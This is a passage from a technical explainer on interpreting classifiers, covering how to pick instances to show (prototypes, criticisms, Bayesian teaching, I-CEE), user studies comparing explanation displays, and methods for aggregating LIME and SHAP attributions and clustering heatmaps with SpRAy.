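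*ExplainReduce* (2025) selects explanations by how well they reproduce the classifier's predictions. It starts with a large collection of local explanations, which are simple models like LIME's, and looks for a small subset that reproduces predictions within a set margin of error on as many instances as possible. In its experiments, the chosen subsets matched or exceeded the fidelity of submodular pick and two other methods. This criterion is closer to what a reader needs to predict the classifier, but the comparison did not test whether people learned more from the subsets.

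### Prototypes and criticisms

Readers who also want to see what the instances are like can look at prototypes, which are instances that represent many others, such as a typical photo of a dog breed. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* that prototypes alone encourage people to overgeneralise. Their method, MMD-critic, therefore adds criticisms, which are instances that the prototypes represent poorly.

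MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two collections. It relies on a similarity score k(x, y), which is high when two instances are alike. For a dataset and a set of prototypes:

MMD² = (average similarity within the data) − 2 × (average similarity between data and prototypes) + (average similarity within the prototypes)

The first term is fixed. Prototypes that are similar to the data make the second term larger, and prototypes that differ from one another keep the third term small. Both reduce the distance. MMD-critic chooses prototypes greedily, adding the instance that makes MMD² smallest at each step. If the similarity score meets certain conditions, the same 63% guarantee applies to the reduction in MMD².

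For example, suppose a dataset has ten photos of dogs, with six sitting, three running and one in a costume. If photos of the same kind have a similarity of 1 and all others have a similarity of 0, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between each kind's share of the data and its share of the prototypes. The best single prototype is a sitting dog, which gives an MMD² of 0.26. Adding a running dog lowers it to 0.06, and then adding a second sitting dog lowers it to 0.016.

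MMD-critic then finds criticisms with a witness function, which subtracts an instance's average similarity to the prototypes from its average similarity to the data:

f(x) = (average similarity of x to the data) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

With the three prototypes, f is −0.07 for the sitting dogs (6/10 − 2/3), −0.03 for the running dogs (3/10 − 1/3) and 0.10 for the dog in a costume (1/10 − 0). The costume photo has the largest absolute value, so it becomes the criticism. When the method picks several criticisms, an extra term favors sets whose members differ from one another. Without that term, the method might choose five nearly identical photos of dogs in costumes.

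Kim, Khanna and Koyejo tried the method on four people in a pilot study. Each question showed six groups of animals, such as different kinds of fox, and asked which group a new photo belonged to. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, reproduces the results:

| What participants saw of each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
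| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| A random selection | 55% | 1.31 |
| All the photos | 56% | 1.86 |

Participants did better with a few well-chosen photos than with all of them, and took less time. But four people are too few to establish that criticisms improve accuracy, especially as the scores with prototypes alone varied widely (a standard deviation of 41 percentage points). The NIPS reviewers (2016) also noted that the study did not compare its method with other ways of finding unusual instances. One of them suggested that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked just as well.

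The study also measured how well people learned the groups, not how well they could predict a classifier. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) classes MMD-critic as a "before the model" method because it uses only the data. MMD-critic would choose the same prototypes and criticisms for two classifiers that treat the same photos in opposite ways, unless the similarity score or the grouping depends on the classifier.

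One way to make prototypes reflect the classifier is to group instances by the class it predicts for them. *Alike Parts* (2026) defines a prototype as an instance together with its predicted class, and describes recent methods that derive their similarity measure from the classifier's predictions. One of them, A-PETE, also sets the number of prototypes to show. A simple way to check the quality of such a set is to give every instance the prediction of its nearest prototype and count how often this matches the classifier's prediction.

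A penalty can also determine the number of prototypes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an older method by Bien and Tibshirani in which each prototype covers the instances near it. The method looks for the set of prototypes with the lowest sum of three quantities: the number of instances that no prototype of their own class covers, the number of times a prototype covers an instance of another class, and the number of prototypes multiplied by a constant λ. A higher λ means fewer prototypes and more uncovered instances.

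People seem to choose examples that together represent the whole collection. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) compared people's choices with those made by several automatic rules. Rules that selected a representative set matched people's choices better than rules that selected only for typicality or only for variety. The comparison measures what people choose to show, which may differ from what helps people learn.

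### Selecting examples as a teacher would

Teachers choose examples by thinking about what a student will conclude from them. Bayesian teaching does this by simulating a learner who updates beliefs after seeing examples, and it favours examples likely to lead this learner to the right belief. When the subject is a classifier, the right belief is about what the classifier actually does, including its mistakes. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes using the method to find a few training images that convey how an image classifier represents its classes.

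Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, applied it to single predictions. In their experiment, people saw a target image and had to say which of two classes the classifier had assigned to it. One target was a photo of a barn that the classifier had labelled a flagpole. The method looked for four training images, two of flagpoles and two of barns, that would lead the simulated learner to expect this label. Its rule was:

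P(examples | target, label) ∝ P_L(label | target, examples)

P_L is the probability that the learner gives to the classifier's label after seeing the examples. The learner calculates it by comparing how likely the target is given each pair. If the target is three times as likely given the flagpoles as given the barns, P_L is 3/4. The researchers counted a set of examples as helpful if P_L was above 0.8. For the simulated learner, they used a neural network of the same design as the classifier, assuming it would judge images roughly as people do.

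The experiment had 631 online participants, who each judged 150 images. The table compares those who saw only the target and the class names with those who also saw helpful examples and heatmaps.

| Correct guesses of the classifier's label | No explanation | Examples and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

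Without explanations, people mostly expected the classifier's answer to match their own, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. The explanations made people better at predicting the classifier's errors but slightly worse at predicting its correct answers.

The overall improvement depends on the choice of test images. The researchers deliberately included 100 errors among the 150 predictions. If the classifier had been right 90% of the time and people had answered at the same rates, their overall score would have fallen from about 80% to 75%. At these rates, the explanations help overall only if the classifier is wrong more than about 36% of the time. People might respond differently to a more accurate classifier, but a test set with this many errors favours anything that makes readers more suspicious.

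The heatmaps also seem to account for most of the improvement on errors. Across the whole experiment, showing examples had no significant effect compared with showing none. Helpful examples did better than "random" ones when the classifier was right, but the difference was not significant when it was wrong. The researchers had chosen the "random" sets to range evenly from misleading to helpful, as measured with the simulated learner. The result therefore shows that the choice of examples matters, but not that Bayesian teaching is better than picking images at random.

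### Adapting the examples to the reader

Yang and colleagues used one simulated learner for everyone, although a birdwatcher and a beginner may need different examples. Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *I-CEE*, present a method that takes the user's expertise into account. It has three steps:

1. I-CEE extracts a set of concepts from the classifier, which may correspond to visual properties such as colour or shape.
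2. The user labels some images. From the answers, I-CEE estimates how well the user applies each concept, on a scale from 0 to 1, and builds a simulated user who makes similar judgements.
3. I-CEE ranks the training images by how much they should teach this user, and shows the top ones with the classifier's predictions and heatmaps.

I-CEE's ranking draws on the hypercorrection effect, a finding in psychology that people learn more from correcting an error when they were confident in it. It scores an image by how much the heatmap lowers the probability the simulated user assigns to the classifier's label. A large drop does not guarantee that a real person would learn much from the image.

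Rong and colleagues first tested the idea on two simulated users who had to distinguish coloured shapes, one recognising only colours and the other only shapes. The colour user learned to predict the classifier's outputs well from examples chosen for that user, but poorly from examples chosen for the shape user. In another simulation, with low-resolution photos, I-CEE did worse than two standard methods for choosing a machine learning model's training examples.

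They then compared I-CEE with Bayesian teaching in a study of 100 people, half assigned to each method. Participants saw 20 explained images and predicted the classifier's labels for 15 new ones, once for birds and once for traffic signs. For traffic signs, accuracy was 11.5% higher with I-CEE (p = 0.007). For birds, accuracy did not differ significantly overall. On the six bird images that the classifier had misclassified, the I-CEE group was right 46.3% of the time and the other group 40.3%, but the researchers did not report whether this difference was significant.

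The study did not really test whether examples should differ from person to person. Rong and colleagues chose the images for a single simulated user who could distinguish only two of the four classes in each task. To put participants in a similar position, they first had them study only two classes. Everyone in the I-CEE group then saw the images chosen for the simulated user.

The result on traffic signs may also have a simpler explanation. According to the researchers, Bayesian teaching picked examples that showed the important features of only two of the four classes, while I-CEE's examples helped people distinguish all four. Requiring examples from every class might have brought much of the same benefit. The human study had no group that saw random examples, so it can't show how much either method improves on random selection.

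### Matching the selection to the purpose

No study has compared all these methods on the same task, so the choice between them is partly a matter of judgement.

| Purpose | Instances to look at | What they may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how the classifier usually behaves | A random sample | Rare behaviour |
| Compare its right and wrong answers | Equal numbers of true and false positives and negatives | How common errors are |
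| Find faults to fix | Errors only, starting with the most confident | Shortcuts that give correct answers |
| Learn where one class ends and another begins | Borderline cases, with similar cases from the other class | What typical cases look like |
| Check for suspicious features | Submodular pick | How a feature's effect varies between instances |
| Get to know the data | Prototypes and criticisms | The classifier's reasoning, if the method uses only the data |
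| Learn to predict the classifier | Bayesian teaching or I-CEE, with every class included | Whatever the simulated learner gets wrong about the reader |

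## Comparing inputs and predictions directly

The simplest step after choosing instances is to compare the inputs with the classifier's predictions, without feature attributions. This can be enough to reveal a serious fault. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler et al., 2022) gives the example of Twitter's automatic image cropping. Ordinary users noticed that it favoured white people over people of colour.

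### Eliminating candidate rules

Suppose a reader knows only that the bank approved applicant 2, who has a high income, a clean record and no guarantor. Many rules would produce that approval. The table lists seven of them and, for each, the applicants for whom the bank's decisions contradict it.

| Candidate rule | Applicants who rule it out |
|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 4, 6, 8 |
| Approve if income is high | 4, 5, 7 |
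| Approve if the record is clean | 3, 6, 7 |
| Approve if income is high and the record is clean | 3, 5, 7 |
| Approve if income is high or the record is clean | 4, 6, 7 |
| Approve if at least two of the three answers are "yes" | 7 |
| Approve if income is high and the record is clean, or if there is a guarantor | None |

Applicant 1 eliminates none of the seven rules, because they all approve someone with three favourable answers. Applicant 7, who has only a guarantor, eliminates five of the six wrong rules, and any refused applicant then eliminates the sixth, "approve everyone". So two more applicants are enough if the reader picks them well. But a reader who saw everyone except applicant 7 still couldn't tell the correct rule from "at least two of the three". An instance is useful when the remaining rules disagree about it, so it helps to work out what each rule would predict before looking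 at the answer.

This works quickly only because the list is short. Of the 128 possible classifiers that approve applicant 2, 32 also approve applicant 7 and refuse applicant 8, including one that approves nobody else. If the correct rule is missing from the list, the reader may end up with no rules, a sign that they need new ideas, or with a wrong rule that fits everything they have seen.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

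Applicants 2 and 4 differ only in their payment record, and the bank approves applicant 2 but refuses applicant 4. The classifier receives only the three answers, so the record must have made the difference. A reader can conclude this without a list of candidate rules. Comparing applicants 2 and 8 is less helpful because they differ in both income and record, and either could explain the refusal. Pairs that differ in only one feature are therefore the most informative for finding out which feature matters.

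The conclusion applies only to people whose other answers match those of the two applicants compared. Applicants 1 and 3 also differ only in their record, but both have a guarantor and both get the loan. The eight applicants form 12 pairs that differ in only one answer, four for each feature. A guarantor changes the decision in three of its four pairs, while income and record each change it in one.

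Real data may contain few such pairs. With 20 yes/no questions there are more than a million possible applications, and only 20 of them differ from a given application in exactly one answer. Some pairs may be missing altogether because two features always occur together. Suppose everyone in the bank's files with a high income also has a clean record, and everyone with a low income has missed payments. The files then contain only applicants like 1, 2, 7 and 8, and four rules fit all of them:

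- approve if there is a guarantor or a high income
- approve if there is a guarantor or a clean record
- approve if there is a guarantor, a high income or a clean record
- approve if there is a guarantor, or both a high income and a clean record

Reading thousands more files of this kind would not separate these rules, so the reader has to edit an application and submit it. If they change applicant 2's record to show missed payments, the bank refuses, which rules out both rules that accept applicants on high income alone. If they restore the record and lower the income, the bank refuses again, which leaves only the correct rule. The distinction makes no practical difference while the two features stay linked, but it matters once someone with a high income and missed payments applies.

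### Testing a grid of images and predictions

Sixt and colleagues tested how well people can find the features a classifier uses by looking at images and predictions, and whether two kinds of explanation work any better. They created images of two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. Peeky's movable pair of legs points inwards and Stretchy's points outwards. Because the researchers generated the images, they could control every attribute and knew which attributes might mislead the classifier.

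They built in two biases. When the position of the legs was ambiguous, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue, so colour gave the classifier extra information. When the position was clear, Stretchies mostly had rounder blocks and Peekies more cubic ones, but shape added no information beyond what the legs showed. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

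A classifier may ignore a bias in its training data, so the researchers also measured what theirs had learned. They changed one attribute of an image at a time and counted how often the prediction changed, as with the loan pairs above. Changing the posture altered the prediction almost as often as changing the shape. However, changes in legs, colour and shape moved the classifier's score in a consistent direction, while changes in posture or background did not, so the researchers counted legs, colour and shape as relevant.

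In the main study, 240 people with academic degrees each saw one of three displays:

- **Image grid.** Fifty images in five columns, from "very certain" Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchy, according to the classifier's score. This was the baseline, with no explanation beyond the predictions.
- **Counterfactuals.** Rows of artificial images in which an animal gradually changes so that the classifier's score moves from one class towards the other.
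- **Concepts.** Sets of images with highlighted regions that correspond to patterns in the classifier's internal activity.

Participants then said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding of the task, which left 192.

| Attribute | Predictions changed by altering it | Correct with image grid | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with concepts |
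|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 41.7% | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 7.1% | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape (relevant) | 3.9% | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 2.6% | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 2.3–3.6% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Participants scored far better with the grid than with the concepts, where they scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Many expected the concept display to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently, but it often highlighted the whole animal, so they could not tell whether the colour, the shape or the legs mattered. The exclusions are unlikely to explain the low scores, because they removed more people from the concepts group (21 of 80) than from the grid group (9 of 80), and those people had probably understood the task least.

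The overall difference between the grid and the counterfactuals was not significant (p = 0.44). Counterfactuals helped more people recognise that legs and colour were relevant, but also led more people to think the background was. The background changed slightly in the artificial images, and 12 of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this concluded that the background was relevant. The researchers had not planned these comparisons of single attributes, so they are weaker evidence than the overall result.

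Colour was the hardest attribute to find with the grid. Participants' comments suggest this was because many of them expected every image to fit a hypothesis. One argued that colour could not matter because there were blue animals of both kinds. That reasoning works in the loan example, where one exception is enough to discard a rule. But the image classifier weighs several features, so colour can influence its score without settling the answer. A blue Stretchy disproves only the rule that all blue animals are Peekies, and being blue could still make Peeky more likely. Participants who thought in terms of likelihood handled such exceptions better. For a classifier of this kind, a reader can check whether colour matters by comparing how often each colour appears at each end of the grid, or by looking at pairs that differ only in colour.

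### What a fair comparison requires

These results suggest that researchers should compare any explanation method with showing people the same number of inputs and predictions without explanations. If one group sees 50 explained images and another sees nothing, the first group may do better simply because it has seen 50 predictions. Asking people whether they would use the model is not a good substitute, because in pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

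Showing people an explanation can also make them worse at predicting a classifier. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people studied images with a classifier's predictions, either alone or with an explanation, and then predicted its answers for other images. A control group saw heatmaps that marked only what stood out visually and were therefore uninformative about the classifier. This group predicted the classifier's answers less accurately than people who had seen no explanation.

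However, the grid may have worked unusually well for Peeky and Stretchy. People could learn what the animals looked like within minutes, and the images varied in only a few ways. The researchers also named the five attributes and asked about each one, so participants did not have to come up with candidates themselves. Someone looking at photos of real animals might never think to check for a copyright tag. Sixt and colleagues add that other biases could be easier or harder to see, and that they do not know which visual design is best for each method. Their study is strong evidence that explanations should be compared with this baseline, but it does not show that a grid would do as well with ordinary photos.

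### Showing similar instances

*Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) gave people a harder task with real photos. The classifier decided whether a picture was about baseball, and most of the non-baseball pictures showed other sports. For each of 60 pictures, 149 participants gave their own answer, predicted the classifier's answer, and then saw it. One group saw only the pictures. From the 21st picture on, the other group also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours, the images closest to it on a map of the features that the classifier's neural network extracts.

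| Mean number of correct predictions out of 20 | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Picture and neighbours (from the second block) | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

By the third block, the group shown neighbours did clearly better than the group without them (p < 0.0001), but both groups' scores were low. The classifier was right about 14 of the 20 pictures in every block, so anyone who recognised the pictures correctly and always expected the classifier to be right would have scored 14. The group with neighbours barely beat that score, and the group without them never reached it, even after seeing dozens of predictions. One participant wrote, "The only thing that changed over the course of the experiment was my confusion." Others did find a pattern. One decided that the field and the uniforms mattered more than bats and gloves.

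Neighbours helped most when they belonged to the class that the classifier chose, and people did worse when they didn't. Seeing neighbours also made people worse at recognising baseball themselves. Participants with neighbours classified 98.9% of the pictures correctly in the first block, before they saw any neighbours, but only 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two. Glasgow and colleagues report that just 56% of them classified one picture correctly, compared with 99% of the other group. People who use neighbours to understand a classifier may therefore start to share its mistakes. The researchers deliberately chose many pictures whose neighbours belonged to the other class, so the effect may be smaller with ordinary pictures.

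Typical examples of a class can be more useful than the nearest neighbours. In the user study in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, 98 people judged a classifier's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Each digit appeared with three examples of the class that the classifier had chosen. One group saw the examples closest to the digit, and the other saw examples more typical of the class. On a five-point scale of correctness, people who saw typical examples rated the classifier's errors lower (2.49 against 2.83) and its correct answers almost the same (4.33 against 4.35). A badly written digit can resemble badly written digits from the wrong class, and clear examples make the mismatch easier to see. The study measured how well people spotted errors, and they might need different examples to learn to predict the classifier's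 output.

### Combining neighbours with an editor

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) presents an interface, built at MIT, that combines nearest neighbours with input editing. The main example is a neural network that classifies single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram as normal or as one of three abnormal types. The network is 98.3% accurate overall but only about 70% accurate on the two rarest classes.

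For each heartbeat, the interface finds its neighbours, the 50 training heartbeats that the network represents most similarly. It shows how many neighbours belong to each class and overlays their curves, so the user can quickly see whether the neighbours agree. The editor lets the user stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of the heartbeat and see how the neighbours change. The researchers chose these four operations with a cardiologist because they match how doctors think about heartbeats.

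Eleven physicians and three fourth-year medical students tried the interface while thinking aloud. They also used a version that gave the network's prediction and probability, and used LIME to highlight the important parts of the curve. Each version came with 12 heartbeats, four of which the model had misclassified.

| How often participants agreed with the model | LIME | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
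|---|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| When it was wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With LIME, participants agreed with wrong predictions at least as often as with right ones. Seven first leaned towards the correct class and then found reasons to accept the model's wrong answer. With neighbours, participants more often hesitated and asked for more information about the patient. The percentages are rough because there were few participants and they varied widely. No version showed the prediction without an explanation, so it is hard to tell how much the neighbours helped people and how much the LIME highlights misled them.

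The editor did not improve these figures, but ten participants used it to test ideas about the model. One suspected that the model had classified a heartbeat as "ventricular ectopic" because it was narrow, and predicted that stretching it would make the neighbours more normal. It did, and the participant became more confident in the model's answer. This was good evidence that width affected the prediction, but not that the prediction was right. In fact, another participant said that heartbeats of this class should have a broad spike.

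Other edits were harder to interpret. Participants sometimes expected a change to produce one of the abnormal classes, but the neighbours became more normal instead, probably because the training data contained few abnormal heartbeats. Some participants, especially the students, could not think of anything to test, so an editor is most useful to people who already have a hypothesis.

Another version works with simple drawings. When the inner rings were erased from a drawing of an onion, almost all its neighbours were then drawings of blueberries, which suggests that the model associated inner rings with onions.

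### One edit at a time

In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how people edit inputs. They asked 24 people with varying knowledge of birds and machine learning to try 12 mock-up explanations of a bird classifier. Three of these let users change a photo with six menus, one for each part of the bird. Each menu had two options, the original and one alternative (a red or a blue wing, for example), so there were 64 possible birds. The prediction and the explanation changed with the photo.

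In 61 of the 72 trials with these menus, participants made one edit at a time and undid it before trying the next. Twenty participants found editing useful for understanding the model's reasoning at a high level, but 12 found it overwhelming and 11 struggled to separate the effects of different edits. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the editable and fixed explanations. The explanations were mock-ups and the tasks covered only the most and least important parts of each bird, so the study shows how people like to explore a classifier but not whether they learn to predict its outputs.

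Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that designers might limit users to one edit at a time. This would make each result easier to interpret, but it could hide features that can substitute for one another. For example, Applicant 1 keeps the loan after any single edit, so a user limited to single edits would conclude that no feature matters. Getting a refusal requires removing the guarantor and changing either the income or the record. A better design might start with single edits and then let users keep one edit while they try another.

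People can also mislead themselves by editing inputs until they get the result they expected, a risk that Panigrahi and colleagues mention. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses an AI agent to look for biases in an image classifier. The agent lists several hypotheses, writes code to test them and revises the list after each experiment. It is instructed to describe what the high-scoring images have in common without being influenced by its earlier hypotheses, a precaution that people could also take.

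A reader may also learn more from making their own edits than from a prepared set. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to work out hidden rules from inputs and outputs. With randomly chosen inputs, it stopped improving after about ten examples, but it did better when it could choose further inputs itself. It did worse when the researchers gave it those same inputs and outputs without letting it choose them, so the benefit did not come only from better data. Newer models may behave differently, but Geng and colleagues cite similar findings about people, who gained little from tests that someone else had chosen.

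### Explaining a surprising word

Sometimes a reader already knows that a feature matters but not why. Qu and colleagues' study of product reviews began with words that classifiers had learned to associate with an unexpected opinion. "Problems" counted as evidence of a positive review because satisfied customers write things like "no more problems". "Fit" counted as negative in reviews of car products because customers seldom mention the fit unless it is bad.

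The researchers assigned 300 people to six groups of 50. Each person judged whether four such words pointed to positive or negative reviews, described situations in which customers might use them that way, and said whether an AI system should treat them as strong evidence. One group had no help. Its members got the direction right half the time, as if they were guessing. The others had one or two of these aids:

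- a pie chart of the share of positive and negative training reviews that contained the word
- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews that contained it
- common phrases that contained it, such as "without any problems" or "problems since", with a few reviews for each

The table shows which groups did significantly better than the group without help.

| Aid | Direction of the word | Accepting it as strong evidence | Describing valid situations |
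|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | Better | Better | No clear difference |
| Reviews | No clear difference | Better | Better |
| Phrases | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.056) | Better |
| Reviews and pie chart | Better | Better | No clear difference |
| Phrases and pie chart | Better | Better | Better |

The pie chart showed people the direction of a word but not the reason for it, and they did not find it significantly more helpful or understandable than having no aid. The reviews showed them reasons, but they could not tell the direction, probably because everyone saw equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. A random sample of reviews containing the word would have shown the direction too, at least roughly. Phrases did more to organise the evidence, and only phrases combined with a pie chart improved all three results.

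All these aids describe the training reviews and their star ratings, not the classifier's predictions. They worked because the classifiers were accurate and the researchers had chosen words that affected their performance. But they can give a wrong impression of how a classifier uses words. These classifiers used single words, so they counted "problems" in favour of a product even when a customer was complaining about problems. A reader who has seen only the phrases might expect the classifier to treat complaints differently. They could check by deleting the word from a complaint and comparing the scores before and after.

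## Combining the explanations of many predictions

A reader who compares inputs with predictions may notice a pattern without knowing which part of the input caused it. Explanations of those predictions can help identify that part. In the husky and wolf experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, after students saw explanations for the ten photos, about twice as many named snow as a possible cue and far fewer trusted the classifier.

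The students also became more certain. At first, even those who suspected snow had speculated about other patterns. But the students answered the same questions twice, and no group looked at the photos again without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change. The experiment also can't show how much the students gained from seeing ten explanations instead of one. A single photo with the snow highlighted might have been enough for many.

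The students combined the explanations in their heads. That works for ten photos but not for ten thousand, so researchers have developed ways to combine explanations by computer.

### What averages show and hide

The simplest way to combine feature attributions is to average them. The mean absolute attribution of a feature is the average size of its attributions, ignoring their sign. For the loan classifier, the mean absolute SHAP attribution is 0.375 for the guarantor and 0.125 each for income and the payment record. These averages correctly suggest that guarantors matter most, but they don't show that an applicant without a guarantor needs both a high income and a clean record.

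The signed mean averages attributions with their plus and minus signs kept. Over the whole population, the signed mean of the SHAP attributions described earlier is zero for every feature. SHAP measures how the average prediction changes when a feature's value becomes known, and across the population the rises and falls cancel out. The signed mean can show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction only within a subset. For example, the guarantor's signed mean is +0.375 among applicants with a guarantor and −0.375 among those without one.

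Averages can also hide an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Suppose a classifier has two yes/no features, coded as 1 and 0, and all four combinations are equally likely. Its output is 1 if exactly one feature is 1, and 0 otherwise. Learning the value of one feature leaves the average output at 0.5, and then learning the other moves it to 0 or 1. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the features can be learned, so each feature gets half of the change, +0.25 or −0.25. The table compares this classifier with one that outputs the mean of the two features and so has no interaction.

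| Features | "Exactly one" output | Its attributions | "Mean" output | Its attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | +0.25, +0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25, +0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | +0.25, +0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25, −0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | 1 | +0.25, +0.25 |

For both classifiers, each feature has a mean signed attribution of 0 and a mean absolute attribution of 0.25. Someone who saw only these averages could not tell them apart, although the two classifiers give different outputs for three of the four inputs.

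A plot with one point per instance preserves more of this information. In a SHAP beeswarm plot, each feature has a row of dots, one per instance. A dot's horizontal position gives the attribution, and its colour gives the feature's value. For the "mean" classifier, all the dots for the value 1 are on the right and all those for 0 are on the left. For the "exactly one" classifier, both colours appear on both sides, so the reader can see that the effect of a feature varies. The reader can find out what it depends on by colouring the dots for one feature by the value of the other. This is easy with two features, but 20 features form 190 pairs. The low rating in the experiment by Truss and colleagues suggests that people may also find beeswarm plots hard to read.

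Averaging causes similar problems with images. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the example of a neural network that recognises ships. In some photos it relies on the wheelhouse, in others on the sails or the bow. The average of all the heatmaps highlights the centre of the image, so it shows none of these parts.

### Whether summed LIME weights represent the model

LIME explanations of texts are harder to average because most words appear in only a few texts. Submodular pick scores a word by the square root of the sum of its absolute weights in all the explanations. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) tested whether this score identifies the words that matter most to a classifier.

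They suspected that it would overrate common words, because many tiny weights can add up to a high total. They proposed two alternatives. The average importance divides a word's total absolute weight by the number of texts in which it has a weight. The homogeneity-weighted importance reduces the original score of words that are important for several classes at once. To calculate it, let S(c, j) be the square root of word j's total absolute weight in the texts that the classifier assigned to class c. Dividing S(c, j) by its sum over all classes gives the word's share for that class, p(c, j). The entropy of these shares measures how evenly they are spread:

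H_j = −Σ_c p(c, j) log p(c, j)

The new score multiplies the original importance I_j by a factor between 0 and 1:

I_j × (1 − (H_j − H_min) / (H_max − H_min))

H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropy of any word. A word that matters for only one class keeps its full score, while the word whose importance is spread most evenly across classes gets zero.

For example, suppose a classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative, and three of the words have the following weights.

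| Word | Weights | Original score | Average | Homogeneity-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.01 in 400 reviews, half of them positive | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0 |
| awful | 0.40 in 9 negative reviews | 1.90 | 0.40 | 1.90 |
| Tuesday | 0.50 in 1 negative review | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The original score ranks "the" first. The average corrects this, but it ranks "Tuesday" first because of a single review. Only the homogeneity-weighted score ranks "awful" first.

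Van der Linden and colleagues compared the scores by deleting words. They removed the words of each text in the order of the global ranking and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. With f(k) as that probability after k deletions, the result for up to K deletions is:

(1 / (K + 1)) × Σ_k (f(0) − f(k)), for k from 0 to K, averaged over all texts

A good ranking produces a large drop early because the most important words are removed first. The researchers tried this on two neural networks. One classified sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews as positive or negative with 85% accuracy. The other assigned newsgroup posts to 20 topics with about 75% accuracy.

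The original score did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and no better for the first few words. Both alternatives did clearly better on both tasks. The average was slightly ahead on the reviews, while the homogeneity-weighted score was ahead by more on the newsgroup posts, likely because a word can be decisive for one of the 20 topics and irrelevant to the rest, which lowers its average.

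This result suggests a weakness in submodular pick, which uses the original score to decide which words to cover. It may choose a text because the text's explanation includes common words that hardly affect the classifier. The problem should be smaller when each explanation contains only a few words, as in the human experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, because words with tiny weights are seldom included. Deleting words also tests only whether a ranking is right. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show how the words combine, and van der Linden and colleagues did not test whether people learned anything from the rankings.

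### Clustering explanations

Instead of averaging all the explanations, researchers can first sort them into groups that look alike. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method for this called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It treats each group of similar heatmaps as a possible strategy of the classifier, and has four steps:

1. **Compute the heatmaps.** SpRAy explains the classifier's score for every image of interest, such as all the horse photos. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels, so that their shares add up to the score.
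2. **Shrink them.** It reduces all heatmaps to the same small size, which speeds up the analysis and makes them comparable.
3. **Cluster them.** It measures how similar each pair of heatmaps is and groups those that are strongly linked.
4. **Pick out the interesting clusters.** It looks for signs that the groups are clearly separate and shows them to a person, who decides whether each strategy is legitimate.

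The third and fourth steps use spectral clustering. Let W be the matrix whose entry w_ij is the similarity between heatmaps i and j. Lapuschkin and colleagues put the row sums of W in a diagonal matrix D and calculate L = D − W. The eigenvalues of L show how many groups the heatmaps form. If there are k groups with no similarity between them, exactly k eigenvalues are zero. If the groups are weakly linked, k eigenvalues are small and the next one is much larger, a jump called an eigengap.

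Suppose two heatmaps highlight a horse and two highlight a corner of the photo. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between heatmaps from different pairs. Each row of W then adds up to 1.2, and the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The jump comes after the second eigenvalue, so there are two groups.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photos. The classifier was of an older type, called a Fisher vector model. SpRAy found four strategies:

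- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting the tag in upright photos
- detecting the tag in wide photos
- detecting wooden hurdles and other things associated with riding

The tag probably formed two clusters because SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, and the tag's position varied with the shape of the photo. A cluster therefore does not always represent a separate strategy, since two clusters may differ only in where the same object appears.

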